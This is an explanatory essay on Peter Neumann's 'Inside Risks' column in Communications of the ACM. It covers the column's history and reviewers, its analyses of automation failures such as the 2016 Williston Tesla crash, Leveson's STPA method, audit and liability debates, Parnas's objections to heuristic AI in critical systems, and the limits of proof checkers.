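# Peter Neumann's "Inside Risks" column and its view of AI system risks

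## The column, its founder and how it was produced

"Inside Risks" is a column about how computer systems fail and how those failures affect people. Its subjects have included voting machines, passwords, medical devices, leap years and Wikipedia. It first appeared in July 1990 in Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. Peter G. Neumann, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International in California, founded and edited the column and wrote much of it. He died on 17 May 2026, aged 93.

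Neumann was a designer of operating systems before he started the column. At Bell Labs in the 1960s he was a central figure in Multics, an early operating system that many people could use at once. He let nobody write a line of code there before submitting a complete specification of the module in English, according to Eugene Spafford and Simson Garfinkel's *In Memoriam* in Communications of the ACM (2026). He moved to SRI in 1971 and stayed for more than five decades. From 1973 to 1983 he led the design of the Provably Secure Operating System, in which a program could reach only those objects for which it held an unforgeable token, called a capability. The design had a formal specification, so that mathematicians could in principle prove things about it. Nobody built it, because the proof methods of the time were not good enough. The idea returned after 2010 in CHERI, a processor design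 by SRI and the University of Cambridge that has since reached commercial chips. Neumann liked to point out that Multics had solved the year-2000 date problem in 1965 and that its design had made stack buffer overflows (a program writing past the end of its allotted memory) impossible. Both problems still appeared in the column around 2000.

### From mishap reports to a printed page

Readers supplied the raw material for "Inside Risks". In 1976 Neumann founded Software Engineering Notes, the newsletter of ACM's software engineering group, and a column in it collected computer-related mishaps. That column grew into the RISKS Forum, also called the RISKS Digest, a moderated online digest of such reports. In *Annual Report Relating to the ACM Risks Forum*, Neumann (2024) says the forum began on 1 August 1985 at the request of Adele Goldberg, then ACM's president. He ran it until April 2026.

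Readers e-mailed Neumann incidents, corrections and arguments, and he chose among them and sent out the digest. Neumann (2018), in *Annual Report of the ACM Committee on Computers and Public Policy*, reported that as much as 90% of the mail reaching his RISKS mailbox was spam, even after filtering, so regular contributors put an agreed string in the subject line to mark a genuine submission. He published 38 issues in the year to June 2018 and said his own time was the main limit on how many he could publish. Highlights from the digest then went into Software Engineering Notes. The column was the most condensed of the three. Neumann (2008), in *Illustrative Risks to the Public*, wrote that it "distills some of the discussion" in the Forum.

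*Illustrative Risks* is Neumann's index to the cases, mostly one line each, with symbols for the kind of harm and cause. An asterisk marks a potential danger to life, "h" an accidental human error, "f" a flaw in design or implementation, "e" a faulty upgrade or maintenance, and "i" confusion at the interface between person and machine. Neumann attributes few of the cases to the machine alone. A keystroke error during an upgrade wiped out a data warehouse in Norway and took half the country's banks offline for a week, and he coded it "he". He gave an asterisk, "h", "i" and a doubtful "f" to the case of a driver who followed a car navigation system into a supermarket.

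Material passed in both directions between the Forum and the column. In his March 2000 column, held in SRI's online archive *CACM Inside Risks*, Neumann described failures at the start of the new year. An automated radio station in New Zealand kept replaying the 11 p.m. news from New Year's Eve, because 99 is greater than 00, and some banks charged for the same transaction day after day. He referred readers to volume 20 of the Forum, from issue 71 on, for background. In a November 1999 column on internet filters, Neumann and the privacy campaigner Lauren Weinstein cited a case from the Forum in which a filter had blocked middlesex.gov because of its name. After a 2002 column on web addresses that mix look-alike letters from different alphabets, Forum contributors went on to discuss the confusion between a small L, a capital I and the numeral 1.

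Neumann was open about most of the limits of this way of gathering evidence. He drew mainly on cases that were already public, said that some needed further study, and marked a few as possibly bogus. When readers complained that the Forum was nearly all failures, he replied that there seemed to be very few real successes. He may have been right, but the archive is a large collection of examples with no count of the systems that worked, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it.

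### The reviewers

Drafts went to the ACM Committee on Computers and Public Policy, which Neumann chaired. Its long-standing members were Steve Bellovin, Peter Denning, Virgil Gligor, Jim Horning, Nancy Leveson, David Parnas, Jerry Saltzer and Weinstein. Horning served until January 2013. Kevin Fu, who works on medical device security, joined that year, and Zeynep Tufekci and Ben Zorn followed in June 2017. Leveson, a system safety specialist at MIT, and Parnas, a software engineer, wrote several of the columns most relevant to automation.

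The members did most of this work by e-mail. Some columns, Neumann reported, appeared "only after intense interactions with the authors", and in a few of those cases the reviewer became a coauthor. The committee also advised him when a submission to the Forum looked controversial. By 2024, ACM had moved the committee's wider policy role to its governing council, and the group served mainly as an editorial board for the column.

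Reviewers and authors were often the same people. Four committee members wrote "Wikipedia Risks" in December 2005, and they sign it as members in SRI's copy. Neumann or a sitting member wrote or co-wrote roughly seven in ten of the 40 columns published from 2009 on. This overlap probably made the review better at catching technical mistakes than at questioning assumptions the whole group shared. Neumann wanted a broader membership. He noted that for most of 2016–17, Parnas was the only member from outside the United States and Leveson the only woman.

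Neumann was never the column's only writer. By his own list, he wrote nine of the twelve columns in 1991. In 2004 he wrote two, and the rest came from the committee or from guests such as the cryptographer Bruce Schneier. A claim in "Inside Risks" is therefore the view of whoever signed that column, and not necessarily Neumann's.

### The publishing record

The column filled one page inside the back cover every month from July 1990 to June 2008, for a total of 216 columns. Its name was a pun on that position and on an insider's view of risks. Moshe Vardi then asked for the page back. According to Neumann, Vardi told him that the column was the most popular thing in the magazine but wanted the space for other purposes. From February 2009 the column ran as a longer article in the Viewpoints section, nominally three times a year.

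The column kept to that schedule until 2015 and came close to it until 2020. Only six columns appeared between the start of 2021 and February 2025. Neumann attributed the slowdown of 2023–24 to surgery, a broken leg, the workload from his research projects and "fewer new risks other than AI and misinformation" to write about. He was also trying not to repeat himself, which was hard. He had complained in the 2018 report that most of his 1995 book, *Computer-Related Risks*, was still valid.

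The tributes to Neumann give different numbers of columns because they count different things. Senki's *In Tribute to Peter G. Neumann (1932–2026)* credits him with having written or guided 216 consecutive monthly columns through June 2008. The obituary in Communications of the ACM credits him with curating more than 250, which fits the whole run. Neumann's own numbering reached 254 with Leveson's column of October 2023, and SRI's archive has two later columns, for a total of 256. He last wrote a column alone in June 2023. In November 2024 he and Ulf Lindqvist wrote about detecting computer misuse, and in February 2025 he and many others wrote a column calling for standards in memory safety, meaning protection against errors such as buffer overflows.

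The February 2025 column seems to have been the last. SRI's list still ended with it in December 2025, and none appears to have followed in 2026. ACM has apparently announced nothing about the future of the column or the Forum, whose final issue is dated 12 April 2026. On 25 August the owner of *The RISKS Forum Mailing List* told subscribers that a group of Neumann's friends and fellow researchers was exploring "possible paths forward" for the community, but did not name a new moderator. Lindsay Marshall, who keeps the searchable archive at Newcastle University, promised to maintain the site as long as possible but could not say whether anything new would appear on it.

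### How much of it was about AI

Judging by their titles, very few "Inside Risks" columns were about artificial intelligence. Of the 144 columns from November 1999 to February 2025, two have titles that name artificial intelligence or play on the phrase: "Artificial Stupidity", by Peter and Dorothy Denning, in May 2004, and "The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence", by Parnas, in October 2017. Neumann also lists 112 earlier titles, going back to July 1990, and none of them do, so the total is two out of 256, or less than 1%.

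Titles are a crude measure, since a column can discuss AI without mentioning it in the title. The most likely candidates are "Computers as Substitute Soldiers", by Chris Demchak and Sy Goodman, from February 1995, and Neumann's "Risks of Automation" from October 2016. *Peter G. Neumann*, the Communications of the ACM index of his articles, also lists "Disinformation theory" (October 1996) under artificial intelligence and machine learning. But it lists "Risks of anonymity" under architecture and hardware, so its labels are weak evidence. Counting all three as AI columns would still raise the share to only about 2%.

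Elections were a far more common subject. At least twelve titles mention elections, voting or polling, and eight of those ran in a November issue. More than twenty contain some form of the word "secure". Many of the others concern privacy and surveillance, cryptography, the year-2000 problem or the engineering of safe software. The Forum's case index has a similar balance, with "Robots and Artificial Intelligence" as one of 39 categories, which also include ships, telephone fraud and chess.

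No column title after 2017 mentions AI, which is odd because AI became the most discussed technology in computing during those years. In 2024 Neumann named AI as one of only two sources of new risks, but the next two columns were about misuse detection and memory safety. Readers looking for the column's view of AI have to rely on a few pieces that address it directly and many more about automated systems in general.

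### Five terms

Those pieces rely on a small vocabulary in which ordinary words have narrower meanings than usual. The example of a pedestrian crossing with signals, on a busy road outside a school, is enough to explain these meanings.

*Trustworthiness* is the degree to which someone can show that a system meets its requirements. A pedestrian crossing, for example, must never give cars and walkers a green light together, must give a child enough time to cross, and must prevent outsiders from altering its timing. Neumann used the term to cover requirements for safety, security, reliability and survivability (the capacity to keep working through attacks and breakdowns).

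*Trust* is people's reliance on the system, whether or not that reliance is justified. A child who steps off the kerb when the walk signal lights up trusts the crossing without knowing anything about its controller, and would do the same if the controller were faulty. Neumann titled his September 2003 column "Risks in Trusting Untrustworthiness".

The *total system* is everything that affects the outcome. It includes the lamps, the controller and its software, the data link to the city's traffic office, the staff who set the timings, the drivers, the children, anyone who might break into the control box, and the weather. An engineer who examines only the controller will miss most of the ways a child could get hurt.

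Safety is the standard example of an *emergent property*, a property of the whole system that an analyst often cannot derive from the parts alone. Even if every lamp and circuit at a crossing works as its maker specified, a car can still hit a child because ice has made the braking distance longer than the signal timing allows. Leveson put the idea in the title of her November 1995 column, "Safety as a System Property".

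*Assurance* is the evidence and argument that a system will behave as required. For the crossing, it might include a proof that the software can never light both greens, inspection records, measurements of how long small children take to cross, and an argument from these to the claim that the crossing is safe. A crossing can be safe without assurance, but then nobody can show that it is, and its trustworthiness is low no matter how many children have crossed there unharmed.

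## How the column explains failures of automated systems, and whom it holds responsible

Neumann gave his fullest account of automation in "Risks of Automation", his column of October 2016. He argued that risks keep appearing where the parts of a system interact with each other, with their users and with their surroundings. On airliners, for example, the entertainment system tended to share a local network with the flight controls, perhaps without enough separation. Either could work correctly and still give an intruder a way into the other. Four months earlier, *The Risks of Self-Auditing Systems* (Mercuri and Neumann, 2016) had described about half a dozen implementations of TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, with security holes that emerged only when the browser's side and the server's side ran together.

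Neumann used self-driving cars as an example that involved people. Google's test cars drove cautiously and obeyed the signs, and human drivers rear-ended them, probably because they followed too closely and did not expect such caution. Google also monitored the cars' backup drivers and found that their attention drifted, perhaps because the cars drove so well.

Neumann did not oppose automation. He thought the record of Google's self-driving cars looked vastly better than that of human drivers, and he saw "considerable hope" in the technology. But he considered driving harder to automate than flying in some respects. A car must recognise what an object is against a confusing background, and may have a fraction of a second to respond, whereas an aircraft usually needs only to detect that something is there and has minutes to respond.

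### The Williston crash

Neumann's main example was the first known death in a car under automated control. On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a truck turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S. The car hit the side of the trailer and passed underneath, which sheared off the car's roof and killed its driver, Joshua Brown. The fullest account is *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB reported that Brown was using Autopilot, Tesla's name for a set of functions that include automatic steering and speed control. The car was doing 74 mph in a 65 mph zone, and its collision warning and emergency brakes did not activate.

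Neumann wrote a year before that report and repeated the explanation current at the time, that neither Autopilot nor Brown noticed a white trailer against a bright sky. The car had a camera and a forward radar, and Neumann suggested adding lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The investigation pointed to a broader problem. CarAdvice's *Fatal Tesla Autopilot crash due to ‘over-reliance on automation, lack of safeguards’* explains that Autopilot worked as programmed when it missed the truck, because Tesla had not designed it to recognise one crossing from a side road. It was meant for motorways with entry and exit ramps. BloombergNEF reported that Tesla had warned owners not to use it on roads like the one at Williston, but that the software let them do so at up to 90 mph.

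Brown had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes he spent on Autopilot, and did nothing to control the car for at least the last two minutes, according to EHS Today (2017). Neumann also passed on a report that Brown had been watching a Harry Potter film. The truck driver had told journalists this, but an NTSB investigator, Ensar Becic, told the board "we are quite certain that was not the case", as quoted in Climax Newsroom's *NTSB says driver in fatal Tesla crash was overreliant*. The correction affects how one assigns responsibility, because Tesla's design had allowed Brown to keep his hands off the wheel for long periods, and the film story makes the crash look like the result of his recklessness alone.

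Neumann thought "Autopilot" was the wrong name for a system that demands the driver's constant attention. He was probably right that the name misleads people, but he offered no evidence that it had misled Brown, and the NTSB did not mention it in its statement of probable cause. The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to give way combined with Brown's inattention, which it said resulted from overreliance on the automation. It listed the system's "operational design" as a contributing factor because the design let Brown disengage for long periods despite Tesla's warnings.

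NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, had investigated whether the emergency braking or Autopilot in 43,781 Teslas "may not function as designed", and closed the case in January 2017 without a recall (NHTSA 2017). The NTSB asked a broader question, which was what the design allowed a driver to do. The NTSB's question fits Neumann's approach better, since a search for a broken part would have missed most of what went wrong at Williston.

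### The mileage claim

In discussing the crash, Neumann made a comparison with human driving that does not hold up. He wrote that one death after "a reported million miles of driving" might not be significant, and that it was far better than human driving. That rate would have been about 94 times worse than the US average, which Tesla's statement of 30 June 2016 put at one death per 94 million miles. The same statement gave the distance driven with Autopilot on as just over 130 million miles. Neumann quoted another part of the statement, so he may have dropped the "130".

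With Tesla's number, the claim is no longer false, but it is still unproven. At the average US death rate, we would expect about 1.4 deaths in 130 million miles, and one or none about 60% of the time. A single death is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate anywhere between one per 23 million miles and one per 5 billion. The comparison also favors Tesla, because its customers used Autopilot mostly on highways, in new and heavy cars, while the national average includes city streets, old cars and motorcycles. Neumann's other remark, that one death might not mean much, was correct. The NTSB listed the lack of good mileage data for automated cars among the safety issues it examined.

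### Handing control back to the driver

Engineers grade automated driving by levels. Brown's Tesla was Level 2, which means the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises at all times. At Level 3, the driver may stop supervising in certain conditions but must take over when the car asks. Neumann quoted the journalist John Quain, who wrote that drivers in a Virginia Tech study of Level 3 cars took an average of 17 seconds to respond. At 65 mph, a car travels 1,621 feet in that time, more than five football fields.

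The multiplication is right, but the 17-second response time depends on how the car asks the driver to take over. A driver who gets a calm request well in advance has little reason to hurry. In the original study, *Human Factors Evaluation of Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving Concepts*, Blanco, Atwood and colleagues (2015) ran three experiments with prototype cars on test tracks, and only the third involved Level 3. Its purpose was to compare ways of asking the driver to take over. Across the study, the best methods included something other than a visual signal.

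Other figures are similar. Schwarz cites data suggesting that drivers of highly automated cars may need about 15 seconds to take over, and as long as 40 seconds to drive steadily again. The United Nations regulation on Level 3 systems requires at least 10 seconds for the handover, during which a car at 65 mph travels about 950 feet. Neumann's general point therefore holds, since a driver cannot be relied on to take over immediately. But his calculation does not describe the Williston crash, because Brown's car never prompted him to take over.

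Don Norman, a specialist in design and human factors, drew a stronger conclusion, which Neumann quoted with approval: partial automation is a disaster waiting to happen, and only full automation will do. In Norman's words, "The better the [partial] automation, the more dangerous it becomes." The reasoning is that people stop watching a machine when they rarely have to intervene.

Norman's claim that automation becomes more dangerous as it improves is true only if drivers' attention declines faster than the technology improves, which can happen but does not have to. Suppose a car meets a situation it cannot handle once every 1,000 miles, and its driver fails to step in one time in 100. That gives one uncontrolled event per 100,000 miles. A better car might need help only once every 10,000 miles. If its more relaxed driver fails one time in five, there is an uncontrolled event every 50,000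 miles, and the better car is twice as dangerous. If the driver fails only one time in 20, the better car is twice as safe.

Safety data since then support Norman's preference for full automation more than the claim about partial automation. Researchers at Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reported in 2025 that its cars had about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas. Their comparison covered 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, said in 2024 that it had found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Neither result shows that a good driver-assistance system is more dangerous than a poor one. Testing that would require comparing systems of different quality on similar roads with similar drivers.

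Not every contributor to "Inside Risks" shared Norman's view. Leveson wrote in October 2023 that total autonomy was a reasonable goal for many relatively simple systems, but that taking human ingenuity and adaptability out of complex ones would lead to disaster.

### Accidents in which nothing fails

Leveson's columns explain how a car can do what its makers specified and still kill its driver. In February 2014 she and William Young compared the traditional model of an accident to a row of dominoes. A broken part or a person's mistake starts a chain of events, and removing any domino stops it. They thought the model suited simple machines. In systems with a lot of software, parts that all meet their specifications can still interact in ways that cause harm.

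Her February 2020 column, "Are You Sure Your Software Will Not Kill Anyone?", uses the example of a gun to distinguish reliability from safety. A gun can be equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded shopping mall, but firing it is safe only in the desert. The safety of software also depends on where it is used. The rocket navigation code that was safe on Ariane 4 led to an explosion when engineers reused it on Ariane 5.

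Leveson said that in 40 years she had seen hundreds of software-related accidents, and that none came from a faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. If so, neither testing nor mathematical proof will prevent most accidents, because both check the software against its requirements and cannot show that the requirements are wrong. Exhaustive testing is also impossible. She cited an estimate that TCAS, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, has 10^40 possible states.

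Leveson's evidence comes from accidents in physical systems, and it does not fully apply to security. In an April 2003 column, Andrew Wright described the Sapphire worm, which spread through Microsoft's database software because the code did not check the length of an incoming message. The worm left Bank of America customers unable to withdraw money from 13,000 cash machines. The missing check was an ordinary programming error, which Leveson had not found behind the accidents she studied, but attackers look for such errors.

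Leveson proposes treating safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person or a program, sends commands to a process, receives feedback and keeps a model of the process's state. Many accidents happen because that model is wrong. For example, a pilot who believes a stalling aircraft is flying normally does not give the command that would save it.

Her method for finding such accidents in advance is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The school crossing from the previous section is enough to show the steps. The analyst begins with the loss to prevent, which is a car injuring a child, and the hazard that leads to it, which is a moving car and a child on the crossing together. The next step is a diagram of who controls what. The traffic office sets the timings, the signal controller changes the lights, drivers and children respond to them, and the push-button and parents'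 complaints provide feedback. The analyst then takes each command in the diagram and looks for four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the command "give the cars a green light", they might be these:

| How the command goes wrong | At the crossing |
|---|---|
| The controller gives it when it is unsafe | The cars get a green light while a child is in the road |
| The controller does not give it when it is needed | The cars never get a green light, and impatient drivers go through the red |
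| The controller gives it too early, too late or out of order | The cars get a green light before a slow walker has reached the kerb |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The cars keep their green light for so long that children stop waiting and run across |

The last step is to ask how each of these could happen. In the slow walker's case, if the road is 9.6 metres wide and the traffic office assumed an adult's pace of 1.2 metres per second, the controller will treat the crossing as empty after 8 seconds. A small child walking at 0.8 metres per second needs 12. For the last four seconds the controller's model is wrong, although the lamps, timer and software all work. The analysis leads to a new requirement that cars wait until the crossing is clear, so the controller needs a sensor to detect when it is. Leveson and Young's extension of the method to security adds deliberate causes at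 this step. An intruder who shortens the timing produces the same unsafe command, and the same sensor guards against it.

Leveson and Young reported that in careful comparisons STPA found the scenarios that older methods found and many more, apparently with less effort. Leveson developed the method, so she is not a neutral judge, but its wide adoption in industry suggests that engineers find it useful. She and Young accepted that nobody can prove the list of scenarios is complete, because no mathematical model covers a whole system, including its people.

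Leveson also rejects the usual practice of multiplying the failure probabilities of parts to calculate the risk of the whole system. Software does not wear out at random, and it links parts that the calculation treats as independent. She wrote that in virtually every accident she had examined, such an assessment had shown that the accident could not or would not happen. Her objection does not apply to mileage statistics, which measure the whole system on real roads, but these are available only after the public has taken the risk.

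These explanations shift responsibility away from the operator. In her 2023 column, Leveson told engineers to study human factors and to stop blaming operators for accidents caused by flawed software. In practice, her approach makes the people who write the requirements responsible, along with the managers who set the limits they work within.

### Records, auditors and liability

Attributing an accident to a whole system makes it harder to say who is responsible. Neumann's first demand was for records. His February 2003 column "Gambling on System Accountability", in SRI's archive, defined accountability as the ability to know definitively what is happening in a system, particularly during and after accidents and misuse.

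His example was a fraud on the Pick-Six, a bet on the winners of six horse races in a row. The winning ticket, worth $3 million, named the first four winners exactly, including outsiders at 13-to-1 and 26-to-1, and covered every horse in the last two races. The betting system sent its bets to the central computer only after the fourth race, which let an insider wait for the first four results and then change the bet. The conspirators had won the same way before. A spokesman for the system's maker, Autotote, had insisted that hacking it was "absolutely impossible", yet the system kept no record of individual telephone bets.

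Neumann wanted physical or paper records, audit trails that resist tampering by insiders, and honest audits by independent experts. He acknowledged that a complete record of what people do also makes it easier to invade their privacy.

Elections make that conflict worse, because the ballot has to stay secret. In November 2002 Mercuri described a vote in Wellington, Florida, with a single contest on the ballot. It ended 1,263 to 1,259, and the touchscreen machines recorded no choice on 78 further ballots. The elections supervisor said those people had come to the polls and chosen not to vote. Mercuri thought it more likely that the machines had lost their votes. Later that year, machines in Broward County took around 10 minutes to start, when poll workers had been told to expect two. Florida's governor blamed the local election commissioner and her staff for many of the problems, but Mercuri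 pointed to the state examiners and testing agencies that had approved the machines.

By 2016 the column's contributors wanted outsiders to check systems' records, where earlier they had asked only that records be kept. Mercuri and Neumann used the term "self-auditing" for a device that shows an observer only data it has generated itself. Volkswagen had built such a device into its diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and lowered the exhaust readings during them. Researchers from West Virginia University exposed it by driving the cars on roads, where they measured emissions up to 40 times the US limit. Mercuri and Neumann called for routine inspections and spot checks by independent people with access to the source code. They named trade secrecy as a major obstacle. Mercuri had reported in 2002 that the sales terms for Palm Beach County's voting machines made it a felony for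 the elections supervisor to reveal how the machines worked.

Mercuri and Neumann's remarks on voting met more resistance than their call for outside audits. In *letters to the editor* (2016), Joseph Kiniry and Ronald Rivest praised the column but disputed its claim that cryptographic checks on ballots make vote-selling possible. In the polling-station systems they had in mind, voters can confirm that the count includes their vote but cannot prove to a buyer how they voted. Mercuri and Neumann replied that only a small elite could understand such systems, and that in a close election over 95% of ballots would need an independent check. That percentage is right only in the extreme case of a single altered ballot, where voters checking at random have a 95% chance of catching it only if 95% of them check. To overturn a lead of 200 votes, a cheat must switch 101 ballots, and checking about 3%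 of ballots then gives the same chance of detection, though this calculation does not address the objection about public understanding.

Outside auditors can fail too. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on algorithm audits, lists precedents in which the audited company chose, paid or employed the auditor, and others in which auditors struggled to get access. An independent audit is therefore of little use unless the law specifies who picks the auditor and what the auditor may see.

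Neumann raised questions about liability but did not propose a rule. In "Risks of Automation" he imagined a sales contract that calls the car experimental and disclaims responsibility. After a crash, the maker's lawyers could argue that the driver was negligent for trusting the system too much. He compared this with the makers of common operating systems, who warn against using them for critical applications, though customers largely ignore the warning. He concluded that "let the buyer beware" should apply to users as well, which fits poorly with Leveson's advice to stop blaming operators.

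Neumann's tone was sharper seven years later in *Computer-Related Risks and Remediation Challenges* (2023), where he complained that misuses of technology persist from year to year "with relatively few repercussions". He blamed business models that reward short-term gain, and described the rush to put self-driving cars on the road as full of dangerous behaviour. He called for better engineering, more research on assurance and greater oversight. In January 2003, Michael Lesk had offered a plausible reason why repercussions are rare. The harm from bad software is spread over a great many users, who cannot easily turn their separate frustrations into economic pressure. Volkswagen was an exception, since its chief executive resigned and its share price fell, but only after outsiders had measured the exhaust from its cars.

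By late 2026 some of these demands had become law for the largest AI developers in the United States. California already requires developers to report serious incidents. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). On liability, Congress had only a discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for harm to third parties that their models cause and no one intended, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

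## Why its authors distrusted AI methods in critical systems

Neumann and Leveson traced most failures to interactions between a system's parts, but David Parnas objected to the AI component itself. In *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Parnas (2017) argued that AI methods can produce programs that nobody can show to be correct, and that such programs are dangerous wherever the answer matters. As a student at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, he had learned about AI from some of the field's founders and disliked their "Try it and fix it" attitude to programming. His engineering teachers had taught him to analyse a product thoroughly with physics and mathematics, whereas his AI teachers relied almost entirely on intuition.

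### Parnas's argument

Parnas began by saying that in more than 50 years he had not heard a scientific definition of "artificial intelligence", meaning one based on measurement. An engineer can measure whether a bridge carries 40 tonnes but not whether a program is intelligent, so a buyer cannot tell from the label what the program can do.

AI researchers sometimes called their approach "heuristic programming". Such a program "does not always get the right answer," according to an early doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon. Parnas thought people can use rules of thumb safely because most people will refuse to do something plainly stupid, while a computer will follow the rule regardless.

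He allowed two exceptions. A heuristic is safe if it only picks one of several solutions that the specification accepts, or decides the order in which to present them. It is also safe if it only speeds up a search that will either find a solution or establish that there is none. For example, a program looking for the code of a four-digit lock may try birthdays first. If that is a bad guess, the program takes longer, but it still finds the code within 10,000 attempts. A program that tried only birthdays and then reported that no code existed would be untrustworthy.

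Parnas extended the objection to programs that learn, which he described as using data collected during use to improve later performance. Such a program can settle on a mediocre solution, like a hiker who always walks uphill and ends up on a foothill. It can also go wrong because the data it collected was incomplete or biased, and it may fail in unusual situations. He therefore classed machine learning as heuristic too, and concluded: "We cannot trust a device unless we know how it works." He had no objection to AI where a wrong answer, or no answer, does no harm, as with a phone's "personal assistant".

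The missing definition of AI matters less to this argument than Parnas suggested. His objection applies to any program with unknown limits, whatever its makers call it, and he accepted that the label "AI" sometimes conceals a sound mechanism. The important step, from "heuristic" to "untrustworthy", depends on what the column means by trustworthy. A program is trustworthy only if someone can show that it meets its requirements, so a program that gives the right answer nearly every time can still be untrustworthy.

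Parnas nevertheless returned to the definition of AI when he replied to a reader, Uri Kartoun. In a letter printed as *Toward an Equation that Anticipates AI Risks*, Kartoun asked computer scientists to write an equation for the risk of AI, modelled on Drake's equation for the number of civilisations in the galaxy that might communicate. Parnas replied that no formula could reliably predict the risk without a definition. He was right about a single formula for everything people call AI, which would have to cover both chess programs and cars. But one can estimate the risk of a particular system without defining AI, and his own column recommended specific questions, such as whether a computer can safely control a car's speed when it follows another car.

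### The penny-matcher and the parser

Most of Parnas's evidence was stories from the early days of AI. Around 1964 Robert Dupchak, a graduate student, built a small box that played penny-matching, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails and one wins if the choices match, the other if they differ. The box consistently beat Parnas and his fellow students, who decided it must be very intelligent. But it only stored its opponent's past moves and chose its own as if their patterns would repeat.

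Suppose a player has followed two heads with a tail seven times out of ten. If the habit continues, a box that bets on it wins 70% of those rounds, compared with 50% for guessing. The box did well against the students, who did not know how it worked, but a player who knows the rule can work out its next choice and beat it every time. Parnas said anyone who knew what was inside the box would defeat it, and that it would be dangerous to depend on such software in a serious application.

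In the other story, Parnas, then a new professor, asked three famous colleagues how to recognise a good topic for a doctorate. Alan Perlis told him that he would know one when he saw it, and to get out. Allen Newell and Robert Floyd each gave an example of a good thesis and a bad one, and Floyd's bad example was the thesis Newell had called good. That thesis presented an AI program that took a description of a language's grammar and generated a parser, the part of a compiler that divides a program into its constituent parts.

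Newell admired the thesis because it showed that AI could solve practical problems, and he was satisfied that the program worked on the examples its author had tried. Floyd, a pioneer of parsing, complained that nobody could tell him which grammars the program could handle. He could also prove that it handled a smaller class than the known mathematical methods did. Parnas sided with Floyd in wanting to know where the program would fail.

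The stories illustrate the argument well, but they are weak evidence about AI in general. Parnas chose them, most date from the 1960s, and in the parser's case a better mathematical method already existed. No such method is available for many of the tasks people now give to neural networks.

### Programs that almost always work

Parnas warned that programs that "almost always work" are dangerous because people learn to depend on them. They may then miss a failure, or notice it but no longer be able to manage without the program. Don Norman had made a similar point about drivers.

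In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) give the example of OpenAI's speech-to-text system Whisper, which can add phrases that nobody spoke. In medical records, this can produce a wrong list of prescribed drugs. A doctor who has read 500 accurate transcripts has little reason to check the next one.

The warning also applies to conventional software, which people come to depend on in the same way, but the failures of AI programs are harder to predict. Parnas noted that the writers of heuristic programs rarely describe the conditions under which their programs fail, so users cannot tell which results need checking.

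The column's earlier piece on AI, Denning and Denning's *Artificial Stupidity* (2004), satirized programs that fail constantly. In it, a great-grandmother in 2100 explains how the United States automated its government. The trade commission closed a meat company for purveying spam, and the justice department, having heard that it was filing suits, sent Microsoft 500,000 pinstriped jackets and trousers. Current language models rarely make such mistakes. The satire's more lasting point is that the automated departments act on every misreading and nobody is left to stop them, which is close to Parnas's remark about computers following rules of thumb.

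### Proof from the hardware up

Parnas told readers to prefer algorithms that someone can verify. *Toward Total-System Trustworthiness*, Neumann's June 2022 column, set out a long-term goal of verifying whole systems with layered proofs, from the hardware through the operating system and applications to the requirements of the total system. The proof for each layer assumes that the layer below behaves as specified. At the school crossing, a proof that the software never lights both greens gives little assurance if the chip running it sometimes miscalculates.

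Neumann's Provably Secure Operating System had formal specifications for seven layers of hardware abstractions and nine of software, so that proofs "could have been sewn together". He openly acknowledged that such proofs leave a lot out. Edsger Dijkstra had given a conceptual proof that his THE operating system could never deadlock between layers, with programs in different layers waiting for each other forever. Years later, somebody found a deadlock inside a single layer. Researchers had also proved that the instruction set of Morello, an experimental Arm processor based on CHERI, had several critical security properties, but nobody had shown that the physical chip did what the instruction set specified and nothing else. Neumann concluded that total-system trustworthiness "can never be completely achieved", though he considered the attempt worthwhile for new critical systems.

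Neumann discussed AI in a single paragraph, as one of six applications. He wrote that the trustworthiness of neural networks is typically hard to prove, or to evaluate for all possible circumstances, and that training data may be biased by accident or on purpose. Using AI in life-critical systems therefore seemed very risky to him, especially where results must be demonstrably sound, and he cited Parnas in support. His tone was milder than Parnas's, and he added that AI was finding many useful applications.

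For all six applications, Neumann wanted independent checks that the results were correct, or at least within realistic bounds. He compared this to using a trustworthy program to check a mathematical proof, but added that the underlying assumptions and the checker itself must also be correct.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Four years later, mathematicians were using proof checkers on AI output every day. The most popular system is Lean, a language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs, in which a relatively small program called the kernel checks each step. In September 2026, Xena's *FLT* (2026) reported that an Anthropic model had written a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. An AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

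If the checker's kernel is sound, an accepted proof establishes that the stated theorem follows from the axioms it uses, regardless of who or what wrote the proof, or how. This largely answers Parnas's worry about heuristics, because the checker rejects wrong proofs and a mathematician can accept being left without a proof. His exception for searches does not apply here, since an AI that fails to find a proof has not established that none exists.

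A proof can pass the check even if the theorem isn't the one its readers have in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that says no natural numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false. The real theorem covers only positive numbers, while Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of this version would pass, but the opposite mistake can make a statement true and much weaker than intended.

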